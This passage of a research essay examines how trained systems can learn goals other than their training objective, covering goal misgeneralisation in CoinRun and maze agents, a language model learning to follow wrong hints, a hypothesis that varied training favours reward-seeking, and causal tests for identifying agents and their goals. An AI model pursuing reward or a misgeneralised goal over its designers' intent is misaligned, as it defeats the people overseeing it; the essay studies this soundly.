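| Policy | Cheese always on the right: score for either objective | Cheese on each side half the time: reaches the cheese | Cheese on each side half the time: ends in the right square |
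|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Go to the cheese | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always left | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Avoid the cheese | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the training context, the cheese objective and the right-square objective have the same solution set, {always right, go to the cheese}. When the cheese is on each side half the time, only "go to the cheese" satisfies the cheese objective, and only "always right" satisfies the right-square objective.

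These solution sets show exactly which policies an objective permits and which change of context would distinguish two objectives. They don't show which of the two permitted policies a training run will produce. They also don't identify a finished controller's goal, even when its policy is known and the cheese varies. For example, "always right" is optimal for reaching the right square, but it can also be optimal for reaching the cheese if the controller cannot observe the cheese's position.

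To model a player who cannot tell two situations apart, Capucci and colleagues use a lens that copies one choice into both. Applied to the controller, this lens leaves only the policies "always right" and "always left". Each reaches the cheese half the time, so argmax selects both under the cheese objective. A modeller therefore has to decide what the controller can observe before determining which goals fit its behaviour.

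Even then, a rule that accepts a policy does not determine what goal the policy has learned. The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) draws a similar distinction between preference, which actions optimise, and loss, which machine learning optimises. It proposes a research project that would begin by studying how the two are related.

The project aims to design neural networks that provably act on preferences chosen by the designer, no matter what they learn. It had no funding when the proposal appeared. According to the proposal, the guarantee would be limited by the accuracy of the agent's model of the world, because the agent can act only on that model. A controller built to prefer cheese could still go the wrong way if its model put the cheese in the wrong place.

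### Agents that nearly optimise

Trained systems rarely find the exact maximum, so argmax is too strict a description of them. One way to relax it is to choose a tolerance t and accept every choice whose score is within t of the best. Ghani's paper gives a method that works for any selection relation. The relaxed agent accepts a choice in the context k if the original agent would accept it in some context k′ that gives every choice a score within t of its score in k.

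For argmax, Ghani proves that any choice accepted in this way scores within 2t of the best. The bound is 2t because k′ may raise one choice's score by t and lower another's by t.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that two separate agents each accept any move whose payoff is within 1 of the best they could get given the other's move. The pairs (C, D) and (D, C) are now acceptable, because the cooperating player gets 0 and could get at most 1 by defecting. But (C, C) becomes acceptable only at a tolerance of 2, since each player could gain 2 by defecting.

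Under Ghani's definition, relaxing a whole game of simultaneous moves gives the same solution set as relaxing each agent separately, if the agents have finitely many choices. For games played in sequence, he proves only that a near-equilibrium of the whole game consists of near-equilibria of its stages. Near-equilibria of the stages may, when combined, be further from an equilibrium of the whole game.

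The results on sequences also require that the backward pass never magnify differences in feedback. The squaring lens violates this condition because it multiplies feedback by 6 at the input 3, and neural network layers can violate it too. Ghani leaves the application to machine learning for future work.

The definitions already apply to the controller, however. If the cheese is on the left in a fraction q of trials, "always right" reaches it less often than "go to the cheese" by q/2. An agent that accepts any policy within t of the best therefore accepts "always right" as long as q is at most 2t. With a tolerance of 0.05, the cheese can be on the left in up to one trial in ten. By the same calculation, an agent with the right-square objective accepts "go to the cheese" over the same range. Within that range, the two objectives again have identical solution sets, even though the training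 data now contain trials that distinguish them.

At q = 0.02, the two policies differ by 0.01 on the cheese objective. Raising the score of "always right" by 0.005 and lowering the other policy's score by the same amount produces a tie, so "always right" is exactly optimal in a context very close to the real one. But this measures closeness by average scores, not by how much each outcome is worth.

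To make "always right" optimal by changing the values of outcomes, a designer would have to give the right square at least as high a value as the left one when the cheese is on the left. The cheese objective assigns 0 to the right square and 1 to the left in that case, so at least one of these values would have to change by 0.5 or more, a hundred times the change in the scores. A policy that is almost optimal for the supplied objective in training can therefore be exactly optimal for a very different goal.

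## Why the supplied objective need not be the learned goal

It is tempting to read a trained system's goal off the diagram of its training:

1. The designer attaches a loss or reward at the system's boundary.
2. Training selects the system's parameters by that loss or reward.
3. So the trained system pursues the objective that the designer attached.

The first two statements are true of ordinary machine learning, but the third doesn't follow from them. Training determines behaviour only in the situations it covers, so it can't distinguish policies that differ only in other situations, such as "always go right" and "go to the cheese".

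Unlike an entry in a lookup table, each parameter in a neural network affects behaviour in many situations, so training in some of them also changes what the network does in others. The supplied objective alone doesn't determine how behaviour will change in those other situations.

### One objective, two controllers

Suppose the controller on the icy floor has two adjustable numbers, a and b. It receives a signal c, which is positive if the cheese is on the right and negative if it is on the left, and computes a score s = a·c + b. It moves right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is one half when the score is 0. The a term makes the controller respond to the cheese, while a positive b makes it more likely to move right wherever the cheese is.

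Both numbers start at 0, and the cheese is always on the right in training. Raising either number raises the average utility, so gradient ascent increases both. But a small change in a affects the score c times as much as the same change in b, so a grows c times as fast. The table compares a faint cheese signal with a strong one when training stops at a score of 5.

| | Faint signal (c = ±0.5) | Strong signal (c = ±2) |
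|---|---|---|
| Final a | 2 | 2 |
| Final b | 4 | 1 |
| Cheese on the right: score | 5 | 5 |
| Cheese on the right: chance of moving right | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Cheese on the left: score | 3 | −3 |
| Cheese on the left: chance of moving right | 95.3% | 4.7% |

The two controllers have the same costate, learning rule and starting parameters. They differ only in the strength of an input signal, which few designers would count as part of the objective. They behave identically in training, but when the cheese moves to the left, one nearly always ignores it and the other nearly always goes to it.

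With a signal of ±1, a and b grow at the same rate, so training never changes b − a, the score when the cheese is on the left. The controller's behaviour in that case therefore depends only on its starting parameters.

### Coins, corners and keys

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, contains the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in deep reinforcement learning.

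The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin. The researchers trained agents on many different levels, but always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they put it in random places instead, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

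The CoinRun agents' reward was correct throughout, but they scored badly by their designers' measure. This failure differs from reward misspecification, where a system scores highly by doing something its designers did not want.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels made the agents much more likely to go to it. Exceptions this rare barely hurt the three-square controller's performance, so training evidently went on long enough for them to affect what the agents learned. The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the task. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. They still relied on location when the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

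In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it was then offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it usually took the gem (89% of 102 trials). Following colour and following shape would have earned the same reward in training, because the two had always gone together.

A third game rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

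It may even be wrong to assume that a trained system has a single learned goal. The CoinRun agents consisted of a policy, which chose the moves, and a value function, which estimated future reward. The value function gave high estimates near the wall at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference across 950 images. These estimates suggest that the goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place where its value function gave the highest estimates.

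### A language model that follows wrong hints

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across training runs, they varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%, and they also trained a version without hints.

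The influence of hints was measured by asking each trained model 512 new questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without hints.

In CoinRun, running to the end was a perfect strategy in training. By contrast, in the run where half the hints were right, a model that followed every hint would get half the questions wrong. Training still produced hint-following, even though doing the arithmetic reliably would have earned more reward.

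The researchers explain such results with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection. Let s be the amount of the trait in a response (here, 1 if it follows the hint and 0 if not), and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the response's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

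The first term is positive if responses with the trait gain probability on average. The second term covers changes in a given response's trait score, and is zero here because a response that follows the hint still counts as following it.

For example, suppose that half the hints are right and a model follows half of them. When the hint is wrong, the model finds the correct answer 20% of the time. One training step then makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and scales down the incorrect ones to compensate. When the hint is right, following it is correct, so the rate of following rises from 50% to 60%. When the hint is wrong, correct answers rise from 20% to 24%, and the rate of following falls from 50% to 47.5%. Overall, hint-following increases by 3.75 percentage points, although the reward depends only on correctness. If a tenth of the hints were right, the same step would reduce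 hint-following by 1.25 points.

In the actual experiment, the equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in the influence of hints, averaged over three runs per condition. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 features of a larger model's internal activity while training it on arithmetic word problems. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers less active.

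These experiments concern traits, which need not be goals. A model that copies a hint may have the goal of agreeing with the user, or it may just have a habit of copying hints. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. Still, the result shows that a correct reward can strengthen a behaviour that it does not directly reward.

### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

The Price equation accounts for changes between two known versions of a model, but it can't predict later changes without further assumptions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation that predicts how much a behaviour will change per batch of training by multiplying a learning constant, how common the behaviour is, and its average advantage in reward. A behaviour that is ten times as common as another, with the same advantage, should grow ten times as fast. The developers fitted the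 constant to a single run and compared predicted with actual reward gains across 318 runs. Using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began, they could also predict whether a given reward function would strengthen or suppress a misbehaviour.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make traits spread. Most arguments about these pressures have been qualitative. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures so that researchers can test those arguments. The researchers checked the framework in experiments with different reinforcement learning pipelines.

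The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes a model more likely to become reward-seeking, meaning that it works out what will earn reward and does that. A calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the model can practise a trick that works only there up to 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, the model can practise each local trick at most 100 times, but it can still practise a strategy that carries over perfectly 10,000 times.

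The essay's toy model divides the possible advantage of reward-seeking into three parts: it may score better from the start, improve faster with practice, and carry over better from one environment to others. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and the environments are varied enough, it can take over even if it is very rare at first. The essay acknowledges that several assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, practice at solving tasks directly does not improve reward-seeking attempts at the same tasks in the model. A reader objected that motives specific to a situation might make the best strategies easier to find there, which would reverse the second advantage.

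This hypothesis is compatible with the CoinRun result, where more variety made the agents better at pursuing the intended goal. Variety eliminates only goals that fail in some of the training environments. Running to the right is eliminated because it fails when the coin is elsewhere, but no amount of variety will eliminate the goal of doing whatever earns reward, which by definition never fails in training.

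That doesn't mean reward-seeking has to appear. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motives that all fit training about equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The evidence from trained models is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues reported an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find.

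### A second optic for the trained system

A defender of categorical cybernetics can accept all of this and still deny that it counts against the theory. The formalism does not imply that a component adopts the objective at its boundary. When Capucci and colleagues write that a system's goal is to find parameters that optimise an objective, they mean a system that includes the optimiser, and that larger system does reduce the loss. Nothing in the definition of an optic supports attributing the learner's goal to the policy it produces.

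The theory can also represent whatever goal the policy does have. A modeller can describe the trained controller as a second optic, with its own costate and selection relation. If the controller always goes right, the second costate might assign 1 to ending in the right square and 0 to ending elsewhere. Comparing the two optics then shows where their objectives conflict. The modeller doesn't have to change the system to do this. Capucci and colleagues point out that a parametrised process is an ordinary process with its parts arranged differently, so one process can appear in several diagrams with different controllers.

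The defender can add that a full diagram of training includes the input signals, the starting parameters and the learning rule as well as the loss. These are enough to calculate that the controller with the faint cheese signal will go right 95.3% of the time when the cheese is on the left. So the theory can represent goal misgeneralisation and, in small cases, predict the behaviour in advance. For a large neural network, though, the calculation would amount to carrying out the training.

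This answers the charge that the formalism implies something false. It is less help to someone who wants to know a trained system's goal, because they still need a source for the second objective. The training diagram contains two obvious candidates, the supplied objective and the agent's learned value function, which is also a costate. CoinRun is a counterexample to both. The supplied objective would predict that the agent goes to the coin, and the learned value function would predict that it stays at the wall, but the agent did neither.

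Calculating the trained policy doesn't identify the learned goal either, because a modeller can make any deterministic policy optimal by assigning a utility of 1 to the move it makes in each situation and 0 to every other move. This works both for a controller that avoids the cheese and for one whose steering has jammed, so the existence of a suitable second optic is not evidence that a system has a goal.

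Even among more natural objectives, the optic gives no reason to prefer one. The policy "always right" is optimal both for ending in the right square and for choosing the move called "right", wherever that leads. An optic can represent either objective, but only testing the controller can show which one fits.

### Preferences built into the architecture

Researchers in categorical cybernetics have looked for ways to control what a system pursues. The CyberCat Institute, whose stated mission is to develop theory and software for governing systems that learn and make decisions, lists a proposal for neural networks with invariant preferences among its AI safety posts. The summary on its blog calls this a "technological missing link" between deciding which states of the world are good and designing a network at a low level. Such a link would be unnecessary if attaching the right loss were enough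 to give a network the right goal.

Under the proposal, the designer would write the second objective into the architecture, so nobody would have to infer it from behaviour. But this can't help an observer who already has a trained network of the usual kind.

Another of the posts, *How to Stay Locally Safe in a Global World*, considers the owner of a state machine (a system that moves between a set of possible states) who has marked some states as safe and wants the machine never to leave them. The owner doesn't need to know the machine's goal to meet this requirement. If the right square were dangerous, for instance, "always right" and "go to the cheese" would both be unacceptable, because on the icy floor following either one can lead there, wherever the cheese is.

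The third post, *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*, is about AI systems that make economic decisions in markets and supply chains. According to its summary, these systems create poorly understood risks, especially by undermining the idea that agents are separate individuals. This makes it harder to attach a second objective, because a modeller has to decide where one agent ends and the next begins before asking what objective either has.

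## The causal test: does the system adapt when consequences change?

A training diagram doesn't show what a trained system pursues, so finding out requires testing the system. Kenton and colleagues propose testing whether it would change its policy if its actions had different effects, which is roughly how they define an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

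Dennett had already described agents as systems "moved by reasons". Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that uses experimental results to produce a diagram of a system's agents, their decisions and their objectives. Nobody has to specify in advance which parts of the system make decisions or what their objectives are.

### Rules as variables

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes and a random term. The model's causal graph has an arrow from W to V if the equation for V depends on W. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with either a constant or a different function of its causes.

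In the original icy-floor example, a mouse takes the place of the controller and can't see the cheese before it moves. The model has three variables: the move D, the square X where the mouse ends up, and the utility U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. A move succeeds with probability p, and the cheese is on the right with probability q. The causal graph is D → X → U.

This graph shows what the mouse's move affects, but not why the mouse makes it. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for each variable that represents how the variable depends on its causes. The node added for D is the mouse's policy, the one for X is the iciness of the floor (p), and the one for U is the placement of the cheese (q). If the mouse adopts a different policy when q changes, the graph has an arrow from q to the policy node.

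Most causal models assume that changing one rule doesn't change the others. For example, the law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents violate this assumption because their policies depend on how the rest of the world works.

To find such arrows, an experimenter has to change a rule in a way that the system can learn about before its policy is fixed. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. A mechanism intervention here changes q for all rounds, so the mouse can discover the change and settle on a new policy. Moving the cheese in a single round doesn't count, because the mouse has no chance to adapt in that round.

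With several agents, some might learn about a change while others don't. The earlier theory covered changes visible to everyone or to no one, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends it to more complex combinations.

### The mouse's best moves

If the mouse moves right, it gets the cheese either by succeeding when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability is

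pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, moving right succeeds with probability 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, so moving left succeeds with probability 0.30. In general, the advantage of moving right over moving left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes sign when exactly one of p and q crosses one half.

The table shows how three mice would move after learning about each combination of p and q. One seeks the cheese, one seeks the right square whether or not the cheese is there, and one always moves right because its steering has jammed.

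| p | q | Chance of cheese: right | Chance of cheese: left | Cheese-seeker | Right-square seeker | Jammed mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | left | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | left | right |

All three mice behave identically in the first row. Changing the ice identifies the jammed mouse, and changing the placement of the cheese separates the other two. The test can therefore distinguish an intended goal from an unintended one if the system can still learn. A trained controller with a frozen policy would look like the jammed mouse unless the experimenter also repeated its training.

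### When a response is terminal

The cheese-seeker responds to both the ice and the placement of the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. To identify what a system values for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues label some arrows between rules as terminal edges. An arrow from the rule for W to the rule for V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

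1. The rule for V still responds to the rule for W when W no longer affects anything else.
2. The rule for V stops responding to the rule for W when V no longer affects anything.

The first condition shows that W matters in itself, not just as a means to something downstream. The second shows that V adapts because of its consequences. In both cases, the experimenter cuts off a variable by changing the rules of the variables it directly affects, so that those variables ignore their causes. These changes are also mechanism interventions, so the system can learn about them.

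For the cheese-seeker, the arrow from the cheese node to the policy node meets both conditions. It meets the first because the mouse responds to q, and there is nothing to cut, since U affects nothing else in the model. For the second, the experimenter can set p to 0.5, so that the mouse's move does not affect where it ends up. Both moves then get the cheese half the time whatever q is, so the mouse has no reason to respond to q.

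For the cheese-seeker, the arrow from the ice node to the policy node fails the first condition. If the experimenter sets q to 0.5, the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese, so the cheese-seeker stops responding to the ice. The right-square seeker would still respond, because it wants to end up on the right. For that mouse, the arrow from the ice node is terminal, and there is no arrow from the cheese node.

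### From experiments to a diagram of agents

The first algorithm finds all the arrows and then labels the terminal ones. To check for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, sets W to two different values and looks for a difference in V. Because nothing else varies, any difference reflects a direct effect. The algorithm repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, including the rules. The mouse model has six variables, which makes 30 pairs.

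The second algorithm uses the terminal edges to identify decisions and utilities. A variable is a decision if its rule has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its rule has an outgoing one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through a chain, belong to the same agent.

The algorithm labels D a decision for both the cheese-seeker and the right-square seeker, but it labels U a utility for the first and X a utility for the second. The jammed mouse's policy has no incoming arrows, so the algorithm finds no agent. It also finds no agent in an ordinary causal chain in which X causes Y, Y causes Z and none of the rules respond to one another.

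The output is a game graph, the kind of diagram AI safety researchers had been using to derive incentives. A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, taking an existing game graph and predicting which rules should respond to which others if the graph is correct. A researcher can then compare these predictions with the system itself.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the true game graph under five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

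1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions and utilities are linked by causal paths, and no such path links them to those of another agent.
2. Whatever rules the experimenter changes, every agent chooses the best policy available in every situation.
3. An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
4. Only decisions have rules with incoming terminal edges.
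5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The second condition for a terminal edge relies on the assumption about ties. When the experimenter sets p to 0.5, the cheese-seeker is indifferent between its moves. If it happened to move right when q was 0.9 and left when q was 0.1, it would appear to respond to q even though its move had no effect. The algorithm would then remove the terminal edge and fail to identify the mouse as an agent.

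Real systems are unlikely to choose perfectly, so the size of a change matters too. If p = 0.75 and q falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the best move switches from right to left, but the advantage of switching is only 0.02. A mouse that tolerates losses of that size may not switch. The experimenter must also be able to vary p and q enough to change the best move. If both can vary only between 0.6 and 0.9, moving right is always best, and the cheese-seeker behaves just like a jammed mouse.

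Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive. It excludes assistance games, in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe directly. The robot and the person make separate decisions using separate information, but share a single utility. Because terminal edges connect this utility to all their decisions, the algorithm merges them into one agent. The mechanised graph is still correct, and the mistake arises only when the algorithm divides it into agents.

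The first assumption also excludes two agents who each affect only the other's utility. Suppose Ann's action determines Bob's payoff and Bob's action determines Ann's. Ann's action can't improve her own payoff, so the algorithm labels her action and her payoff as ordinary variables. But she might choose a policy of rewarding Bob for treating her well, and Bob might adapt to it. The theorem doesn't cover agents who use their policies to influence other agents this way.

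If an experimenter only wants to find decisions and can accept some false positives, much weaker conditions are enough. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that change.

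### A recommender that adapts to its users' reactions

Content recommenders may nudge users towards extreme views, because it is easier to predict what people with extreme views will click on. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed to remedy this by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the user's actual clicks. In the game graph for this proposal, the recommended content affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks. The recommender therefore seems to have no incentive to change the user's opinions.

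Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Developers often fit such a model to data on past users. Suppose that seeing angry posts starts to make people click more. A model fitted to the new data will predict more clicks after angry posts, and a recommender trained on those predictions will show more angry posts. The recommender has adapted to a change in how its recommendations affect users, although its reward does not include users' later opinions.

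The mechanised graph shows this as a path from the rule for how users' opinions change, through the rule for predicting clicks, to the recommender's policy. The game graph cannot show this path because it has no arrows between rules. If the developers obtained the predictions another way, the path might not exist, but the game graph would look the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis based on game graphs is reliable only when the rules for everything except decisions are independent of other rules.

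This result came from reasoning about a recommender, not from experiments on one. It shows that an apparently safe design can still allow the influence it was meant to prevent, but not how strong that influence would be in a real system.

Separating rules from ordinary variables also helps clarify what information a system has when it decides. In an earlier model by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, a person can override a machine's decisions. Their diagram showed the machine's policy as an ordinary decision, with an arrow to it from the override, which could suggest that the machine observes whether a person has overridden it before it decides. In the mechanised graph, the arrow runs from the rule for overriding to the machine's policy, so the machine can adapt to how people tend to override it without having information about what they will do this time.

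### Two agents that form one

Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it chooses, and the critic's utility increases as that estimate gets closer to the actual reward.

Suppose action A brings a reward of 1 and action B a reward of 3. Once the critic has learned these values, the actor chooses B. An experimenter then changes the world so that A leads to a state with a reward of 5, and lets both parts learn. The critic raises its estimate for A to 5, and the actor switches to A. If the experimenter makes the same change but holds the critic's estimates at 1 and 3, the actor continues to choose B, because it responds to the world only through the critic.

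The algorithms therefore find two agents with different utilities, and neither utility is the reward itself. But the system as a whole changes its action to obtain more reward, so it would be odd to say it isn't trying to influence the reward. Paul Christiano raised a related problem in 2019. If a modeller treats the actor as a mechanical part and the critic as the only agent, the usual incentive analysis implies the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward.

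The causal test rules out that diagram, because the actor adapts too. But the correct diagram has two agents, and the usual analysis applies only to diagrams with one. Kenton and colleagues suggest a coarser description that leaves out the critic and keeps only the action, the state and the reward. This description has a single agent, whose utility is the reward, and the analysis finds the expected incentives. A reader of their online summary used different reasoning to reach a similar view, arguing that the critic's estimates are best seen as part of the mechanism behind a single agent's decisions.

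Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that the coarser description is legitimate, which Kenton and colleagues had not done. The proof uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model faithfully represents a detailed one. One can predict the effect of an intervention by applying it in the detailed model and translating the result into the terms of the simple model, or by translating the intervention first and applying it in the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both methods always give the same answer. The single-agent model of the actor and critic meets this condition, and its agent chooses the best available policy for obtaining the reward.

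The same approach can measure how far a group behaves like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much each country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent with preferences. They compared their prediction errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

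| Voting system | Reduction in error from treating countries as agents |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others) | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

Under the first two systems, a country responds to changed preferences much as a single agent would. When a random citizen decides, treating the country as an agent gives worse predictions than assuming that nothing changes. The countries have the same kinds of citizens in all three cases, so whether they act as agents depends on how they combine their citizens' choices.

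Every policy is optimal for a constant utility function, so even the jammed mouse could count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if changing the other rules can change how it acts on the same information, a requirement the jammed mouse does not meet.

They prove that parts whose rules never respond to anything can't form a non-trivial agent at a higher level, as long as the higher-level model keeps all the distinctions on which the supposed decision depends. Without those distinctions, an observer can mistake a fixed rule for a changing policy. For example, a controller might always go to the cheese, which it can see. If the observer's model leaves out the cheese's position, the controller will seem to change its policy when the cheese is more often on the right, because it will move right more often.

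### Could anyone run the test?

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their algorithms with examples that they work out by reasoning. When a reader asked how much effort the procedure would take in practice, one of the researchers estimated that it would grow with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. For each pair, though, the experimenter may have to try many settings of all the other variables. The researcher said that the work's main value was to clarify concepts, and that for this purpose the experiments only need to be possible in principle.

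A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a rule. Another reader argued that the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into rules and ordinary variables, but that physical systems don't come with such a division. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar objection, using two versions of the mouse example with the same causal structure. Only one version labels some variables as mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent only in that version.

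The researchers answer that repetition can supply the division. For example, a program might repeatedly choose between slot machines and see what each choice pays. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and payoff in the first. A modeller who leaves out the details of the first round and merges the rules of the two rounds is left with an arrow from the payoff rule to the program's policy. A rule is then whatever persists from one round to the next. A third reader pointed out that this works less well for people and other systems that can reconsider a policy after a single event.

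MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm assumes some of the variables represent the agent's utility, so an experimenter who does not know what a system wants may leave out the variable that matters. Their other objection is that the algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas they think goal-directedness comes in degrees. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on the choice of variables, a point that *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) develops into a general claim about agency.

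Despite these difficulties, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of "functional agency" on the definition, after arguing that many older definitions rely on undefined terms such as "perception" and "goal".

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers systems that choose optimally after each of a large set of changes to their environment. It proves that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the policies of such systems contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that affects their utility, along with the probabilities involved. The proof finds the exact point where the best decision switches as one environment is gradually mixed with another.

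A similar method can use the mouse's behaviour to reveal what it knows about the ice. Suppose that q is 0.9 and that, in a growing share of rounds, the experimenter replaces the floor with one that always sends the mouse the wrong way. The mouse knows how often each floor occurs, but not which one it will get. If the normal floor is used in a fraction m of the rounds, the mouse's moves succeed with probability mp, so it should switch from right to left when mp falls below one half. A mouse that switches at m = 2/3 must be treating p as 0.75.

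### Measured choices and selection relations

The causal test can measure some of what categorical cybernetics postulates about an agent. Neither group of researchers seems to have made this comparison, which is an inference from their definitions. The mouse table lists four situations, the chance of cheese that each move offers, and the move that each mouse makes. It is therefore a partial measurement of a selection relation, which specifies the choices an agent accepts in each context.

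The table contains only two different contexts for the cheese-seeker. In the first and last rows, moving right has a value of 0.70 and moving left has a value of 0.30. These values are reversed in the middle rows. The cheese-seeker always picks the move with the higher value, as argmax predicts. The jammed mouse fits the relation that accepts "right" in every context.

The right-square seeker is harder to fit. It moves right in the first row and left in the last, although each move offers the same chance of cheese in both rows. A relation defined on these chances would have to accept both moves in both contexts, so it would predict nothing. If the outcome is instead the chance of ending in the right square, the contexts differ, because moving right offers a chance of 0.75 in the first row and 0.25 in the last. Argmax then predicts all four of the mouse's moves.

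A modeller must choose the set of outcomes before writing down a selection relation. The terminal edges help with that choice because they show which variable a system responds to as an end in itself. For the right-square seeker, they indicate that this variable is position, so a modeller should use position as the outcome.

The measurement can't establish the whole relation, because no experimenter can try every possible context. A selection relation can also accept several choices at once, while an experiment shows only the one the system made. If the mouse is indifferent and always breaks ties by moving right, it will seem to accept only "right".

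Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, define something even closer to a selection relation. Their theory of causal games combines causal models with game theory. It uses "rationality relations", which link each setting of the other rules in a game to the decision rules a player might adopt in response. These relations can represent a player who always finds the best response, settles for a nearly optimal one, or even minimises utility. An outcome is rational if every player's decision rule is acceptable given all the other rules. When each player makes one decision and gives a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria, as they are for the Nash product of argmax agents.

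A selection relation depends only on how choices lead to outcomes, so it cannot distinguish two situations if each choice leads to the same outcome in both. A rationality relation can distinguish them because its input is the full set of rules. It must also accept at least one decision rule in every situation, whereas a selection relation may accept nothing. Both kinds of relation are assumptions that the modeller makes about the players. Kenton and colleagues use experiments to find out which rules a policy responds to, but their theorem still assumes that agents respond optimally.

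There seems to be no published direct translation between causal games and open games. The two can be linked indirectly through extensive-form games, which represent a game as a tree of possible moves. Hammond and colleagues describe how to convert between these trees and the influence diagrams that causal games build on, and prove several equivalences. Capucci and colleagues translate the trees into open games with the same equilibria.

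This route would probably lose the information the causal test needs. A tree for the mouse would list its moves, the chances of slipping and the payoffs for only one setting of p and q. It would not show how the mouse's policy changes with p and q, so the cheese-seeker, the right-square seeker and the jammed mouse could all have made the move it records.

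## How the verdict depends on the way a system is described

Before an experimenter can test whether a policy adapts to its consequences, someone has to decide where the system begins and ends and which variables to record. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that both decisions can change the result, and the experiment can't settle either.

### Where the system ends in time

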